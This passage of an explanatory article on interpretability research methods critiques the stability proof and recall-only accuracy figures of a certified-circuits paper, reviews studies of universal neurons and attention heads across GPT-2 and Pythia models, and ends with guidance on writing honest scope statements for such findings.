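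1. Take 50 images of one class, such as African crocodiles, and a search method that scores the neurons at the outputs of a network's four blocks and keeps the highest-scoring share in each.
2. Delete each image with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20, and run the search on the rest.
3. Do this 1,000 times, and count how often each neuron makes it into the circuit.
4. Include a neuron if it is in the circuit more than 95% of the time, exclude it if it is out more than 95% of the time, and otherwise abstain. Neurons on which the method abstains are left out of the final circuit.

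The fourth step uses a statistical test with a correction for the 3,840 neurons, because 1,000 runs give only an estimate of each share. The network processes each image only once, so 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 second for a single search.

The guarantee covers any change of up to *r* images, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one. With a deletion rate of *p* and a threshold of τ,

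*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

For *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so *r* = 1. To see where the formula comes from, take two datasets that differ in one image. With a probability of 0.6, the random deletion removes that image, and the search then has exactly the same data in both cases. The share of runs that include a given neuron can therefore differ by at most 0.4 between the datasets. A neuron with a share above 0.95 on the first dataset has a share above 0.55 on the second, which is still a majority. If *r* images differ, all of them disappear together with a probability of *p*ʳ, and the majority is safe as long as

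τ − (1 − *p*ʳ) ≥ 0.5.

Solving this for *r* gives the formula. With two changed images, the share could fall to 0.95 − 0.64 = 0.31, and the guarantee no longer holds.

This argument shows only that the majority vote can't flip. Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the circuit itself remains unchanged. But a neuron needs a share above 0.95 to be in the circuit, and the proof guarantees only 0.55. One different image could therefore turn an inclusion into an abstention and remove the neuron from the circuit. Even if the search included a neuron in every run, the proof guarantees it a share of only 0.6 after the change.

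Protection against one changed image in 50 is also modest, since a bootstrap sample of 50 images leaves out about 18 of them. Protecting against more changes requires a higher deletion rate, which soon leaves too few of the 50 images for the search. With 1,000 images per class, the method could protect against 59 changes and still outperform the ordinary search.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

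To test a circuit, Anani and colleagues set all the other neurons at the block outputs to zero and measured how often the network still recognised the class. They did this for 100 random ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, and for four collections of unusual images. The table gives the average accuracy at the circuit size that worked best for each collection.

| Images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
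|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| OOD-CV: unusual settings, poses and weather (six classes) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-C: blurred images | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-O: objects from outside the 1,000 classes | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuits were also smaller. On ImageNet, the best one kept about a third of the neurons, compared with 70% for the ordinary circuit. But the researchers measured the accuracy in the first row on the same 50 images per class that they had used to find the circuit, so that row does not test the circuit on new inputs.

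The accuracy measure is a bigger problem. They tested the crocodile circuit only on images of crocodiles, so the test measures only recall, and a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%. Neither the paper nor its appendices report the false positive rate, which is the share of images of other classes that the circuit also calls crocodiles.

The results suggest that false positives could be common. On ImageNet-A, the whole network recognised 7% of the images and the certified circuit recognised 94%. Removing neurons can't add information about a picture, but it can remove distractions, which is how Anani and colleagues explain the gain. Their pictures of what the discarded neurons respond to give this some support. For example, many of the neurons discarded for the class "digital watch" responded to hands and wrists. But the search also discards neurons that support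 the other 999 classes, and this alone could push a crocodile circuit towards answering "crocodile" whatever the picture shows.

In the last row, it isn't clear what a correct answer would be, because no image in ImageNet-O shows any of the 1,000 classes. The paper does not explain how the images were labelled. If the labels are the classes that networks mistakenly assign to these images, 98% is a rate of false positives.

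Balanced accuracy would be a fairer measure. Here it is the average of the accuracy on crocodiles and the accuracy on everything else. A circuit that labels every input "crocodile" gets 50%. One that correctly labels 94% of crocodiles gets 96.5% if its false positive rate is 1%, and 52% if the rate is 90%. Bau and colleagues also tested their ski-resort neurons on other scenes, so their 77.7% is easier to interpret than the 94% here.

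Other evidence in the paper doesn't depend on this measure. When the researchers repeated the search on the unusual images, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with their original versions than the ordinary circuits did, although the results for ImageNet-O varied widely. They also tested GPT-2 small on new prompts for tasks like the names task, where a constant answer would fail because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. The certified circuits had 2% to 80% fewer edges than the ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. This is better evidence, though it comes from the best of nine settings for each test.

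The paper also reports very high stability across random seeds, with an average Jaccard index of 0.973 over 40 repetitions. Each repetition used the same photographs and changed only the random deletions, so this figure shows that 1,000 runs are enough, but not how the circuit would change with new photographs.

### Other layers

A result from one layer can be misleading about the next. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examines how neurons affect a model's prediction of the next word. Some neurons raise the probability of a related set of words or numbers, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and others lower it. In GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise probabilities become increasingly common after the halfway point, but those that lower them are more common at the very end. Sampling only the final layers would therefore give the wrong idea of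 what neurons do slightly earlier.

The pattern was nearly the same in five models trained from different random initial weights, and similar in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. So a broad claim about how layers differ can hold in many models even if their individual neurons don't match.

Success in the last block is little evidence about the first three, so the team needs separate random samples from those blocks.

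### Other trained models

Before checking whether a finding holds in another model, a researcher has to decide what would count as the same finding. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways parts of two models can correspond.

| Axis | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | The parts do the same job |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
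| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations |

A finding can generalise in one respect and not in another. Trott tested this with attention heads that attend to the preceding token, which he calls 1-back heads. He used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random seed. At 16 points in training, he measured how much of its attention each head gave to the preceding token and took the highest value in each model.

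This value rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, in every size of model. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' position was much less regular, and Trott describes them as systematic in "*when* but not *where* they appear". In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

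The regular timing is convincing, but some of the figures are weaker evidence than they look. The curves for models of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95, but any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Timing and position are also hard to compare because they have no common scale. Trott acknowledges that he measured only where the heads attend. He didn't test what they contribute to the model's predictions, which leaves open whether the heads match on the functional axis, the minimum he sets for calling two circuits the same.

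Gurnee and colleagues asked the same question about single neurons. They took five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they looked for its best match in each of the others:

excess correlation = average over the four other models of (highest correlation with any neuron − highest correlation with any rotated neuron).

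The rotated neurons are random combinations of the neurons in a layer. The researchers subtracted the rotated neurons' best match because a search through thousands of candidates will always find something similar. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

By this standard, 1,253 of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons were universal, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The models being compared differed only in their random seed, so the shares would probably be lower between models with different architectures or training data. The universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation, but that doesn't mean a neuron with a clear interpretation is likely to be universal, so the team can't assume that its five neurons have counterparts in other models.

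The percentages depend heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that no threshold is right in principle. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on five GPT-2 small models with five million tokens. Late in training, 5.71% of neurons passed the threshold of 0.5, 11.33% passed 0.4 and 2.41% passed 0.6. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage of training were still universal at the next.

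Nandan and colleagues also report that the model's predictions changed substantially when they set the universal neurons to zero, but very little when they did the same to the non-universal ones. This is surprising because about 94% of the neurons are non-universal. The result needs confirmation with a gentler edit, such as replacing each neuron's activation with its average.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the subtraction alone could produce the lower share of universal neurons in GPT-2 medium. If the best match among rotated neurons improves with model size faster than the best match among real ones, the excess correlation falls even when the real matches are just as good. A baseline that stays the same for all sizes would distinguish this effect from a real decline in universal neurons in larger models.

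In image models, too, combinations of neurons seem to carry over better than single ones. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 models and found a shared set of interpretable dimensions, each summarising part of how a model represents images. It did not try to match single neurons, because they have no standard counterparts in other models. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) aligned VGG-type networks and found that the main directions in their weights looked alike in a range of layers, even when the networks were trained on different sets of photographs.

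So if the team wants to repeat its study on a second ResNet-50, it should run the whole procedure again and compare success rates, rather than look for the same five neurons. This comparison only works if the neurons are sampled at random in both networks. The team might find, for example, that the labels are right for 80% of neurons in one network and 40% in the other. It would need enough neurons and ratings to be sure of such a difference, since the ranking of methods that seemed to change between architectures became mostly consistent with more data.

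The number of networks also matters. Five training runs of ResNet-50 give five observations of how training affects a ResNet-50, but only one of how architecture affects the method. As Trott notes, companies and researchers built the available models for their own purposes. Those models aren't a random sample, so the bounds for random samples don't apply to "neural networks in general". A researcher can still define a narrower population, such as ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, and sample from that.

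### What a scope statement has to name

A scope statement should name the inputs, their source and how the researchers chose them, because a circuit can change with the wording of the prompts. It should also give the number of neurons studied, how many the researchers looked at before choosing them, the layers, and each model's architecture, training data and number of training runs. Trott calls one combination of architecture, initial weights and training data a "model instance", and distinguishes it from the "population of interest", all the models the claim is about. A paper should name both, so that readers don't have to guess which models the claim covers.

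The statement should also include where the method failed or made little difference, the part that papers most often leave out of their summaries. The abstract of *Certified Circuits* mentions three architectures and accuracy gains of up to 56%. That figure is the relative gain from 60% to 94% on ImageNet-A with ResNet-101. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the gain was at most about two percentage points on any of the five collections, which is reported only in an appendix. Someone who works with transformers needs the ViT-B/16 result more than the ResNet-101 one.

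In their limitations section, Méloux and colleagues set a better example by making clear what they measured and what they inferred. They state that they tested one family of search methods, that they calculated exact scores only for GPT-2 small on two tasks, and that all three of their tasks follow fairly strict linguistic rules, so open-ended text might give different results. They argue that other search methods should have similar problems because these also average scores over a limited dataset and apply a cut-off.

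An honest scope statement for the constructed study might read:

> We tested the method on five neurons from the last block of one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. We tried the method on ___ neurons, got unsuitable labels for ___ of them, and chose these five by hand. For each of the five, the ten ImageNet validation images with the highest activations fit the label. We did not check images with weaker activations, or whether other images that fit the label activate the neuron. We did not measure the neurons' effect on the network's outputs. We have not tried the method on other blocks, images from other sources, a second training run or another architecture.

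Only the team can fill in the blanks. If it kept no count, it should say so instead. Either way, it could no longer claim that the method "explains the model's neurons".
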